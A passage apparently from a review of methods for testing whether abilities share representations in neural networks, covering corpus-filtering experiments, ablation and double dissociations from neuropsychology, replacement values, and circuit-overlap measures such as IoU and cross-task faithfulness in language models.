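| Across-the-board movement, strict score | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board movement, lenient score | 56.7% | 97.2% |

This does not contradict Howitt and colleagues' result, because Lan and colleagues added simpler versions of the same constructions they tested. The network generalised from "I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon" to longer sentences with different words, but nobody tested whether it also improved on clefts or topicalised sentences. Lan and colleagues used only one seed, and they acknowledge that a network could pass the lenient test by learning that "who" makes "soon" more likely anywhere later in the sentence. The low scores on the strict test also give reason to doubt that the network had learned the full dependency.

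### What a change in the data can show

With matched corpora and enough seeds, this method establishes that experience relevant to A contributes causally to B. It directly tests how abilities develop in networks that learn from ordinary text. It does not show that the contribution passes through one internal representation. Training on "6 months is a long time" might help a network with "a beautiful five days" because the network represents both amounts as single things, or because it picks up a statistical link between "a" and plural nouns. Such examples might also improve its general grasp of nouns and numbers, which would help with many constructions. Testing unrelated abilities alongside B can reveal this. Even if a shared representation did carry the help during training, the finished network might no longer use the same one for both abilities.

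Removal can also change the difficulty of the remaining text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that filtering out direct examples of grammatical constructions had no consistent effect and sometimes appeared to help. One reason may be that direct examples of question formation tend to be complex sentences, so removing them leaves simpler text that is easier to learn from. A control that removes random sentences does not rule this out, so a better control would remove unrelated sentences of the same length and complexity.

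A negative result is just as hard to interpret, because several kinds of example can teach the same thing. If either of two constructions is enough for the network to form a representation, removing only one will make no difference, even if both abilities depend on that representation. The related phrases in Misra and Mahowald's experiment mattered most when direct examples were missing, as we would expect if the two sources were redundant. To test for redundancy, a researcher has to remove the sources in combination. With four sources there are 16 possible corpora, and training with three seeds on each takes 48 networks.

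In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) note that word probabilities may not directly reflect internal representations, so they test filler-gap sentences by intervening on a network's internal states.

### Missed examples and small networks

A search rarely finds every relevant example, so a network may learn from the ones it misses. In Misra and Mahowald's final check by hand, their search had found 17 of 18 examples, and the one it missed was probably a typing error. But such a small sample is also consistent with a true detection rate of 80%, which would leave about 600 examples in the corpus.

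The researchers tested the effect of missed examples by replacing 300 of the detected ones, about 12%, with an impossible word order. If 300 stray examples were enough to teach a construction, the networks should have learned the impossible order, but their results hardly changed. However, related phrases support the real construction and not the impossible one, so the same number of stray examples could teach the networks more about the real one. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem of missed examples by using a corpus that already had grammatical annotations.

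The computation needed to retrain networks limits the method to small ones. Wang and colleagues needed 90 training runs for their filtered corpora, using networks of 115 million parameters. By Lan and colleagues' figures, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was trained on more than a thousand times as much text as Misra and Mahowald's networks. A larger corpus contains more direct examples of rare constructions, so a large model may depend less on related constructions. But it may also have the capacity to form more general representations. Results from small networks could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much large models learn from related constructions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions, which require less computation because they estimate how individual training examples affected a prediction without retraining the network for each removal.

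## Disabling parts of a network and looking for dissociations

Unlike changes to the training data, ablation works on a network that already exists, so researchers can apply it to much larger models. They disable a component, test the network on abilities A and B, and calculate

Damage to A = score on A before ablation − score on A after ablation

and the same for B. If both scores drop, the two abilities may share the component. If only one drops, the other ability apparently does not need it. Both inferences come from research on brain damage, where psychologists have long argued about when they are safe.

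### Single and double dissociations

A lesion (damage to a particular part) that harms ability A and largely spares ability B produces a single dissociation. This does not establish that A and B use different parts, because A may simply be harder. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) compares running with walking. Many people who can walk normally can hardly run, even though both use the same parts of the body, because running demands more of those parts.

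A double dissociation was supposed to rule this out. Someone with a broken leg can throw but not run, and someone with a broken arm can run but not throw, whereas presumably nobody can run but not walk. The table shows made-up scores for a network on two tasks where guessing gives 50%.

| | Score on A | Score on B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 95% | 95% | |
| Part X disabled | 55% | 92% | Single dissociation |
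| Part Y disabled | 93% | 54% | Double dissociation, taken together with X |

Suppose both tasks depend on one resource, and having more of it never lowers either score. Task A scores lower without X than without Y, so removing X must leave less of the resource than removing Y does. Task B should then score no higher without X than without Y, but it scores 92% without X and 54% without Y. A single resource of this kind therefore can't produce both rows, though it could produce the first row alone if task A needs more of the resource than task B does.

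Even when this reasoning is valid, it rules out less than many psychologists believed. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, note that patients show a double dissociation between long-term and short-term memory. The two could still share a very large number of modules, with each using only one module that the other doesn't. A double dissociation therefore suggests that each ability needs something the other does not, but it doesn't show that they have no representation in common.

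### Double dissociations without separate systems

Chater and Ganis tested the inference on a small electronic circuit that received a stream of a's and b's. In one task it repeated each letter as it arrived, and in the other it held one letter and kept producing it. Five lesions destroyed only repetition, nine destroyed only holding, and 16 destroyed both. By the usual reasoning, these results would show that the circuit has one module for repeating and another for holding.

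The circuit was in fact a version of the flip-flop, which stores a single bit in a computer's memory. One pair of logic gates controls whether a letter gets in, and another pair stores the latest letter and produces it. Both tasks use both pairs. After some lesions, the circuit could still pass letters on but could not store them. After others, it kept producing "b" once it had received one. The losses differed because the shared parts can fail in different ways.

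Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, obtained a double dissociation from a network in which every unit matters equally to both tasks. It draws curves by repeatedly computing

x(n + 1) = λ · x(n) · (1 − x(n − 1))

and plotting each value against the previous one. The curve is a spiral if λ, the strength of the feedback, is below 2, and a loop if it is above 2. Each quantity in the formula is an average over a group of units, so no single unit has much influence.

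Suppose the network uses a λ of 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that weakens the feedback by 5% lowers 2.05 to about 1.95, so the network can draw only spirals. Damage that mainly removes inhibitory connections can strengthen the feedback by 5%, so the network can draw only loops. The single-resource argument does not apply because more feedback helps one task and harms the other. Ganis and Chater suggest testing whether a system can do both tasks at once. This network cannot, because λ has only one value at a time.

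The researchers designed these two systems themselves, but Bullinaria and Chater found double dissociations in networks that had learned their tasks. A typical network had eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs. It learned to copy eight-digit strings of ones and zeros, but for the 32 of the 256 strings that began with 1111 or 0000, it had to flip the last three digits. The table shows some of the strongest dissociations.

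| Damage | Errors on ordinary strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All weights rescaled by one factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Removing a single connection was enough to produce either half of the double dissociation. A few units and connections had a large influence on the output but performed no identifiable function of their own, and Bullinaria and Chater do not describe these connections as modules for ordinary strings or for exceptions.

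Dissociations also appeared when the weights were random. In 10,000 cases, differences that should occur by chance about 100 times occurred 806 times. Strings in the same category resemble each other, so errors on them probably violate the significance test's assumption of independence. When the researchers divided the strings into categories by a different rule, dissociations were rarer than expected. Anyone who reports a dissociation should therefore check how often the same test items produce one in untrained networks.

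Plaut's network for reading concrete and abstract words, described earlier, is another case of a double dissociation without separate modules.

### Perception and memory in the visual pathway

In 1968, Iwai and Mishkin published one of the best-known double dissociations, found in monkeys. Monkeys with damage to the back of the brain's pathway for recognising objects were slow to relearn the difference between a plus sign and a square, while those with damage further forward were slow to learn eight pairs of objects at once. The usual interpretation was that the back of the pathway handles perception and the front handles memory.

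In *Functional Dissociations within the Ventral Object Processing Pathway*, Cowell, Bussey and Saksida reproduced this pattern in a model with no separate systems for perception and memory. The model has 32 visual features and three layers of 496 units. Units respond to combinations of two features in the first layer, three in the second and four in the third. Every layer can learn directly which stimuli bring a reward.

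The researchers represented the plus sign and the square by two features each, and each object by four. Removing the first layer slowed relearning of the simple patterns more than removing the third did, but removing the third layer did more harm on the eight pairs of objects. Networks without the middle layer fell in between on both tasks.

In this model, the double dissociation correctly indicates that the two lesions removed different representations, but the labels are wrong. The tasks differed in stimulus complexity as well as in how much the monkeys had to remember, and complexity alone was enough to explain the result. The same problem arises in language models, where tests of grammar and reasoning also differ in length, vocabulary and format.

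### What defenders of the inference reply

The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, who defended the inference in a 1988 book, argued that examples from tiny networks are weak evidence about brains. Ganis and Chater report that he set two conditions for a convincing counterexample. No single neuron should have much influence before the damage, and the experimenter should not choose which neurons to damage by a complicated procedure designed to produce the dissociation. He thought a double dissociation would be very unlikely under these conditions.

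Bullinaria and Chater accept that their networks fail the first condition. The networks had twice as many hidden units as the task required, yet removing one unit could ruin performance. Rescaling all the weights was the only damage they could easily test on networks of any size, and it gave a single dissociation, in which the network generally lost the exceptions and kept the rule. The double dissociations may therefore be a peculiarity of small networks. Ganis and Chater say their network meets both conditions. However, it works so close to the threshold between spirals and loops that a small change in feedback switches it from one task to the other, and few pairs of real abilities are likely to be related in this way.

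The critics also concede that double dissociations are useful evidence. Bullinaria and Chater write that each one challenges any theory in which a single network does both tasks, and that some theories had failed this test. For example, single-network models of reading could not explain why some patients could read irregular words but not made-up ones, while others showed the opposite pattern. They think double dissociations should be treated like any other evidence, and that researchers should use simulations to check whether a rival theory can produce them.

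Random damage can also miss separate systems that do exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 others. If someone removes ten units at random, the chance that all ten belong to division is less than one in a million. Language model researchers avoid this problem by choosing which units to ablate, but their conclusions then depend on how they choose.

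### Zero, mean and resampled values

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the unit's activation. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 to get a variable between −1 and 1 that only task A needs. Setting the activation to zero makes this variable −10, ten times larger in magnitude than any value it took in training. In a transformer, which rescales its activity before each layer, one extreme value can shrink all the others, so performance on task B may drop too. Setting the activation to its mean of 10 removes the variable without this side effect.

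Replacing a unit's activation with its mean can also produce an abnormal value. If the activation is always either 0 or 10, its mean may be 5, a value it never takes. Resampling avoids this by using the unit's activation on another input, though the combination with other units' activations may still be unusual. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) prefer resampling for this reason. They argue that a drop in score after a zero ablation doesn't show whether the unit was important or the network was reacting to abnormal activity.

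But resampling removes only what differs between the two inputs. Replacing a unit's activation on "the keys" with its activation on "the key" may remove the information that the noun is plural, but it leaves everything the two phrases have in common. A unit that supplies the same constant signal on every input can therefore look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under resampling. An experiment that uses different replacements for A and B can create a dissociation or hide one.

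### The dispute over "language units"

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave language models ordinary sentences and lists of made-up words, and selected the units whose activations differed most between the two. Setting these units to zero harmed performance on language tasks more than zeroing randomly chosen units did. The selected units also predicted recordings of brain activity better than random ones did. The results were mixed when the team extended the method to reasoning.

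Hanna and colleagues argue that this does not establish a language network. Some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and a search for large differences in activation is likely to pick them out. Setting one of these neurons to zero disturbs the model far more than zeroing a typical one. Even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. A random sample will contain few of them, so the comparison with random units does not rule out the possibility that the damage comes from the size of the activations.

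The objection about selection is weaker if the researchers ranked units by a significance test, because such a test compares each difference with the unit's own variability, so size alone gives no advantage. The objection about ablation is harder to answer. A good control would ablate equally large units that respond similarly to sentences and made-up words. Testing abilities unrelated to language would also help, since ablating an unusually large unit should harm nearly all abilities.

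In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues applied stricter controls to two other abilities, mathematics and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe or feel). In 11 language models and five models that also process images, they compared the selected units with random units and the units least active during the task. Ablating the least active units sometimes did more damage than ablating the highly active ones. Ablating the units selected for mathematics often impaired theory of mind more than ablating the units selected for theory of mind.

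This is strong evidence against selecting units by their response alone, at least for these two abilities. It does not settle the dispute about language, and it does not fit a simple version of Hanna and colleagues' explanation, which would predict that disabling the most active units does the most damage.

### Dissociations between kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected units by their estimated effect on the answer instead. They used 46 tasks in four domains and six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each item had two versions with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For every neuron in the feed-forward layers, they estimated

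Effect = change in activation between versions × sensitivity of the answer to that activation

A neuron scores zero if its activation is the same in both versions, however large it is. The researchers then took the top-scoring 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other version of each item, and tested the model on another task. The table shows the average loss of accuracy.

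| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Together, these results are double dissociations between every pair of domains. The damage is too selective to be explained by disabling neurons that every ability depends on. Disabling the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the models' reasoning mostly correct, while disabling the physical-reasoning neurons led the models to wrong conclusions, which they still expressed in well-formed sentences.

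The low losses in other domains could partly reflect the choice of replacement values. Two versions of a physics problem may differ in whether a lake is calm but have nearly the same grammar. A neuron that represents grammar would then have similar activations in both, so replacing one activation with the other would do little harm even if the model needed that neuron to understand the problem. But Han and colleagues report similar results with mean and zero ablation, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation.

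Differences in vocabulary are another possible explanation, since social problems mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. GPT-2, an older model that could not solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from the other domains but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The finer divisions therefore seem to depend on solving the problems as well as recognising their topics.

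Still, the experiment disables only the top 0.1% of feed-forward neurons for each task and leaves the attention heads intact. The four domains could share much of the rest of the network, as long- and short-term memory could in Bullinaria and Chater's example.

### Faces, objects and agreement

A network can also develop separate parts without anyone designing them. In an influential 2022 paper, *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise both faces and objects. According to Han and colleagues, each network divided into two subnetworks, one specialised for faces and the other for objects. Two visual tasks can therefore come to use different units even when the same units were available to both. This division does not show whether the networks separated the tasks from the start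 of training or first learned features for both.

The opposite pattern is an association, in which two abilities depend on the same units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports one for agreement in language models. Agreement is the matching of grammatical forms, as when a plural subject takes a plural verb ("the keys are") or a plural noun takes "these" instead of "this".

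A shared representation is a plausible explanation, since both examples depend on whether a noun is singular or plural. But shared units are not enough to establish it, because two tasks can use different variables encoded in the same units, as the two-unit network showed. A stronger test would remove only the direction that encodes number. If this disrupted agreement for both verbs and words like "these" but left gender agreement intact, a shared representation of number would be much more likely.

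### Backups and self-repair

An ablation can also fail to reveal a part that the network normally uses, because another part takes over. Suppose two attention heads each supply the information a task needs. The table gives invented scores for a network that needs only one of the heads and a network that needs both.

| Disabled | Either head is enough | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% | 95% |
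| Head 1 | 95% | 50% |
| Head 2 | 95% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

Disabling one head at a time suggests that neither matters in the first network. In the second, the damage from the two heads adds up to 90 points, although the network has only 45 points to lose. A simple measure of this is

Interaction = damage from both − damage from head 1 − damage from head 2

which is +45 in the first network and −45 in the second. It is zero when the effects simply add up.

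After an ablation, later parts of a network sometimes change their output and restore some of the lost performance, which researchers call self-repair. It happens within a single pass through the network, without further training. One cause is that a later attention head may contribute little when an earlier one has already supplied the answer, but more when the earlier one is disabled. Another is the rescaling between a transformer's layers, which can enlarge the remaining signals when one disappears. Researchers can measure the compensation by repeating the ablation with all later heads and layers fixed at their original outputs. If the damage is greater than before, the later parts had been making up for some of it.

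Self-repair can produce a false dissociation. If tasks A and B both use head 1 but only A has a backup for it, disabling head 1 harms B and spares A. Disabling the backup as well would show that A depends on the same information.

Retraining a damaged network makes dissociations even harder to interpret. Bullinaria and Chater found that networks with spare units recovered completely, so the dissociations disappeared. In networks with barely enough units, retraining could create a dissociation, remove it or reverse its direction. Researchers who want to know what the original network used should therefore test it before any retraining.

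### Inferring a distribution over ablations

Testing every combination of units quickly becomes impractical, since a layer with just 24 units has about 16.8 million possible ablations. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, propose using a probability distribution over all of them. They write each ablation as a mask, a list with 1 for every unit left alone and 0 for every unit set to zero. They then infer which mask was probably in place given that the network did the task correctly, whereas researchers usually measure how well the network does the task under a given mask.

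If p is the network's score on task t with mask m, the probability of the mask is

P(m | t, correct) = [p / (1 − p)] / sum of p / (1 − p) over all masks

They use the odds p / (1 − p) instead of the raw score p because raw scores barely separate good masks from bad ones. With odds, a mask that allows a score of 95% is 19 times as probable as one that allows 50%, but it would be only about twice as probable with raw scores.

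From this distribution they calculate how often each unit is left alone. An irrelevant unit is left alone about half the time, an essential one nearly always, and a harmful one almost never. A unit's importance is

Importance = 1 − H, where H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

and q is the probability that the unit is left alone. The result is 0 when q is 0.5 and approaches 1 as q approaches 0 or 1. If q is 0.9, the importance is about 0.53.

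Nam and colleagues disabled units in a small network that predicts the properties of 350 animals. The network has 36 tasks, each covering one class of property, and a 24-unit layer that represents the current task. Knowing whether a single unit was disabled during successful performance typically reduced uncertainty about the task by only 4.21%, while knowing the full set of disabled units reduced it by 82.6% on average. Most units therefore contributed to several tasks, and the tasks differed mainly in which combination of units they needed. An experimenter who disabled one unit at a time could easily have concluded that the tasks shared nearly everything.

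Interactions between units accounted for only 4.62% of the entropy in this network, where entropy measures how spread out the mask distribution is. One way of comparing tasks by their mask distributions ranked pairs of tasks much as cosine similarity between their activations did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This agreement suggests that the method measures something real, but a simpler comparison would have given nearly the same ranking. The method should be more useful in networks with many backups, but those are usually much larger, and every extra unit doubles the number of masks. Nam and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution from a sample of masks, though they acknowledge that models with billions of parameters may still be too large.

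## Comparing the circuits of two tasks

Circuit comparison starts from the abilities, rather than from a part of the network as ablation does. Researchers find a circuit for each of two tasks, then measure how much the circuits overlap and how well each performs the other's task.

### Finding a circuit

The search treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the output. Each component adds its result to the residual stream, which every later component receives, so the graph has a connection from each node to every later one. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small and about a million in Llama-3.1-8B.

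The researcher prepares pairs of nearly identical inputs that need different answers. For subject-verb agreement, the clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet". A number m measures how strongly the model favors the clean input's correct answer, for example the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.

A connection matters if m changes when that connection alone carries its value from the corrupted input. Testing this directly takes one run of the model per connection, which is too slow for a million of them. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes sensitivities:

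Score of the connection from u to v = (u's output on the corrupted input − u's output on the clean input) · (sensitivity of m to v's input)

Both brackets are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

The estimate assumes that m responds linearly, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a signal is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and m equals the signal up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Corrupting the signal lowers m by 1, but the sensitivity at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients refines the estimate by averaging the sensitivity over several points between the two inputs. At signals of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the sensitivities are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives 1.2, much closer to the true effect of 1.

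The researcher adds connections to the circuit in order of the absolute size of their scores, largest first, until the circuit performs well enough. To test a circuit, they run the model on the clean input but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted input.

Faithfulness = (m with only the circuit clean − m on the corrupted input) / (m on the clean input − m on the corrupted input)

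If m is 0.80 on the clean input, −0.70 on the corrupted one and 0.575 with the circuit, faithfulness is 1.275/1.5, or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues take the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, because getting closer to 1 would mean adding many connections that hardly matter.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out connections that work against the right answer, and it can fall below 0. It also becomes unstable when m is nearly the same on both inputs, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Rai and colleagues had to drop one comparison for this reason.

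### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count the connections they have in common:

IoU = number of connections in both circuits / number of connections in at least one

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the total number of distinct connections in the two circuits. It is 0 for circuits with no connections in common and 1 for identical circuits, so circuits of different sizes can't reach 1. In Hanna and colleagues' experiment, the average circuit for subject-verb agreement covered 0.71% of a model's connections, and the one for remembering the colours of objects covered 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained the whole of the smaller one, their IoU would be only 0.71/3.00, or 0.24.

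Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 213 connections (3% of 7,100), giving an IoU of 213/36,887, or about 0.006. To reach the experiment's median IoU of 0.11, they would need to share about 3,700 connections, roughly half of the smaller circuit and an eighth of the larger one. An IoU of 0.11 is therefore low, but about 19 times the value expected by chance.

The second measure is cross-task faithfulness, the share of performance on task B that the circuit for task A recovers:

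Cross-task faithfulness = (m on B with only A's circuit clean − m on B's corrupted input) / (m on B's clean input − m on B's corrupted input)

Only the list of connections comes from task A. The clean and corrupted inputs and all the activations come from task B. Like transfer, the measure can differ by direction, because A's circuit may perform task B well even if B's circuit performs task A badly.

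### Grammar and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues used both measures to test whether formal and functional linguistic ability are separate in language models. Formal ability means getting words and grammar right, and functional ability means using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. In people, the two seem to depend on different brain areas.

The team found circuits for ten tasks in each of five models with two to eight billion parameters, using 500 examples per task. The formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, matching "he" or "she" to a noun such as "heroine", choosing between "never" and "ever", naming a category ("Roses are a type of flower"), and giving the plural of a made-up word. The functional tasks were identifying who received a gift, which object was in a box, the colour of an object, which years come after a given year, and the capital of a country.

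| | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median IoU | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Median cross-task faithfulness | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Formal tasks overlapped with each other only slightly more than with functional ones, as measured by IoU. The largest overlaps were between very similar tasks. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an IoU of 0.43, while the tasks about gifts, boxes and colours averaged 0.27 with each other. Grouping the tasks by their patterns of overlap didn't separate formal tasks from functional ones.

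The functional tasks are also written in words, so their circuits might overlap with formal ones just because they include grammar. Hanna and colleagues tested this in one model with two tasks that contain no sentences: sums written in symbols, and repeating a random token. The average IoU between these tasks' circuits and the formal ones was 0.09, nearly as high as before, so the wording of the functional tasks is unlikely to be the main reason for the overlap.

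Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, and nearly all the connections common to all tasks joined two feed-forward layers. Hanna and colleagues write that this "backbone" accounts for most of the overlap. But excluding it lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10, so much of the overlap between particular pairs of tasks must come from outside the backbone.

Cross-task faithfulness gave a different result. Circuits recovered more performance on tasks in their own group than on tasks in the other group, and all the formal tasks formed a cluster with no functional tasks in it. The separation was clearer when the team built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

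The team sees a case for both measures. IoU is closer to brain imaging, where researchers check whether two tasks activate the same areas, but it gives vital and marginal connections the same weight. Cross-task faithfulness weights connections by their effect on the answer, which the team considers important when comparing mechanisms. Weighting the overlap by each connection's score might combine the two, but in pilot tests it made all the circuits look very similar, probably because attribution patching ranks connections better than it measures their effects.

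Cross-task faithfulness also has a weakness, because a circuit can score well on another task by leaving out connections that hinder that task. Scores are low even within groups. A typical formal circuit recovers only 11% of the performance on another formal task, so these results do not suggest that one grammar circuit serves all the formal tasks.

### Keeping a circuit and removing it

Two circuits can share important parts and still have a low cross-task score if each task also needs parts of its own.

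| Left working | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only A's circuit (the core and A's own part) | Succeeds | Fails |
| Everything except A's circuit | Fails | Fails |

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, while ablating the circuit tests whether it is necessary. The second and third rows can therefore seem to disagree about the same network. In the second row, A's circuit can't perform task B on its own, which looks like evidence of separation. In the third, the network can't perform task B without A's circuit, which looks like evidence of sharing.

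*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied the second kind of test to six tasks in five models. When circuits were built from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. This would be expected if every circuit contains most of the feed-forward layers, as in Hanna and colleagues' experiment, because ablating any circuit would then disable most of those layers.

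Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks, but they varied far more within a task. Finer units therefore make it easier to find differences between tasks, but harder to know whether those differences are stable.

### Language and arithmetic

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked more closely at a single division. An arithmetic task normally differs from a grammar task in its symbols and instructions as well as in the ability it needs, and any of these could produce a different circuit. The team therefore included several control tasks:

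- To control for vocabulary, the model did the same calculations in numerals ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three").
- To control for instructions, it received the same expressions but had to spell them out instead of calculating them.
- To compare similar structures, it had to find the part of an expression to calculate first ("2 * 5" in "6 + 2 * 5"), or the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence ("students" in "many students study").

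The linguistic tasks were subject-verb agreement, gender agreement, and naming a category. The researchers found circuits in five models with about two to eight billion parameters, usually keeping the top 2.5% of connections. The table shows how much performance each circuit recovered in Qwen3-8B.

| Circuit found for | Calculating, numerals | Calculating, words | Spelling out | Parsing arithmetic | Parsing sentences | Subject-verb agreement |
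|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating, numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Calculating, words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parsing arithmetic | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

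The vocabulary control gave the clearest result. The circuit found for calculations in numerals did almost as well on calculations in words as the circuit found for calculations in words, and vice versa. The two circuits also had a relatively high IoU, so the symbols alone do not determine the circuit.

The instruction control is less clear. The calculation circuit recovered 0.40 of the performance on spelling out, but the spelling circuit recovered 0.48 on calculation, compared with 0.60 for the calculation circuit itself. Kisako and colleagues suggest that spelling needs fewer than 2.5% of the connections, so its circuit included extra connections that helped with other tasks. When they used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 for each task, the spelling circuit did much worse on other tasks.

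Each of the two parsing circuits recovered little performance on the other's task (0.14 and 0.18), even though both tasks depend on how items are grouped. The circuit for parsing arithmetic also did poorly at calculation. The team suggests that, unlike people, the models may not calculate by parsing an expression step by step, which would leave little structure for language and arithmetic to share.

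Kisako and colleagues conclude that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate at all three circuit sizes they tried. The table supports this conclusion more strongly in one direction. The calculation circuits recovered almost nothing on subject-verb agreement, but the agreement circuit recovered 0.24 on calculation, 40% of what calculation's own circuit recovered. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding figure was only 0.02. The team doesn't report how well a random circuit of the same size would do, so it is hard to say whether 0.24 reflects something the tasks share or what almost any circuit would recover.

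The agreement circuit's score of 0.31 on parsing arithmetic is also doubtful. The main experiment scored only the first token of each answer, such as the "2" in "2 * 5". When the team scored whole answers, the agreement circuit recovered less.

Parsing sentences does not fit neatly with the other linguistic tasks either. Its circuit recovered nothing on subject-verb agreement but 0.47 on spelling out expressions, possibly because the answers in both parsing and spelling out begin with an item from the prompt, which the model has to find and either copy or convert. How the model has to use the prompt may therefore matter as much as whether the task is about language or numbers.

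### The same task as text and as an image

Two circuits can share few parts and still perform the same function. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested this in three models that accept both text and images. One of the five tasks was to count how many times an object appeared, either in a list of words or in a picture. The others were arithmetic, finding an object by its position, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene.

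Their circuits consisted of attention heads and single neurons, each at a particular place in the prompt. The team used the smallest circuits with a faithfulness above 0.80. On average these covered 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which take up more tokens. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, so the researchers adjusted the IoU:

Normalised IoU = (IoU − IoU of random circuits) / (1 − IoU of random circuits)

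Random circuits covering 7% and 15% of the components would have an IoU of about 0.05, so correcting for chance would reduce an observed IoU of 0.22 to 0.18. The circuits for text and images overlapped by 18% on average.

The team then divided each circuit into three parts, for the data (the list or picture), the question, and the last token, where the model produces its answer. They swapped one part at a time between the text and image circuits and measured faithfulness again.

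| Part of the circuit | Average overlap between text and image | Effect of exchanging it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Almost none | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Little change |
| Answer | 38% | Little change |

The parts for the question and answer were therefore interchangeable, although they consisted mostly of different components. Random parts of the same size did worse, so the interchangeability isn't explained by those positions being unimportant. Someone who measured only overlap would have concluded that the model handles the same question differently after reading a list than after looking at a picture.

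As with cross-task faithfulness, the exchange changes only which components keep their clean activations. When the text task uses the image circuit's question part, those components still process text. The result shows that the model can do the task through either set of components, as it could with two redundant attention heads. It doesn't show that both sets represent the information in the same way.

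The failure to exchange the data parts is also harder to interpret. A word in a list has no single counterpart in a picture, so the team had to ignore positions and keep each exchanged component active throughout the data. This exchange was cruder than the ones for the question and answer, but the near-zero overlap still suggests that text and images need different processing at this stage.

The team found that a picture's activations resemble those of the matching text only in later layers, after the question's tokens have received information from the picture. Copying these later activations back into earlier layers raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 percentage points, about a third of the gap between pictures and text. The same change usually helped less on text. The model may therefore form similar representations of pictures and text, but form those of pictures too late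 to make full use of them.

### Two versions of one task

All these comparisons assume that a task has one circuit. Rai and colleagues tested this by making 32 versions of four tasks. The versions asked for the same kind of answer but differed in one respect, such as the number of people in a story, the word order or the kind of names. For each version, the team found the 5% of connections with the highest scores using 600 prompts, and tested them on 200 new prompts from another version of the same task. The loss was

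Shortfall = faithfulness of the second version's own circuit − faithfulness of the first version's circuit on the second version

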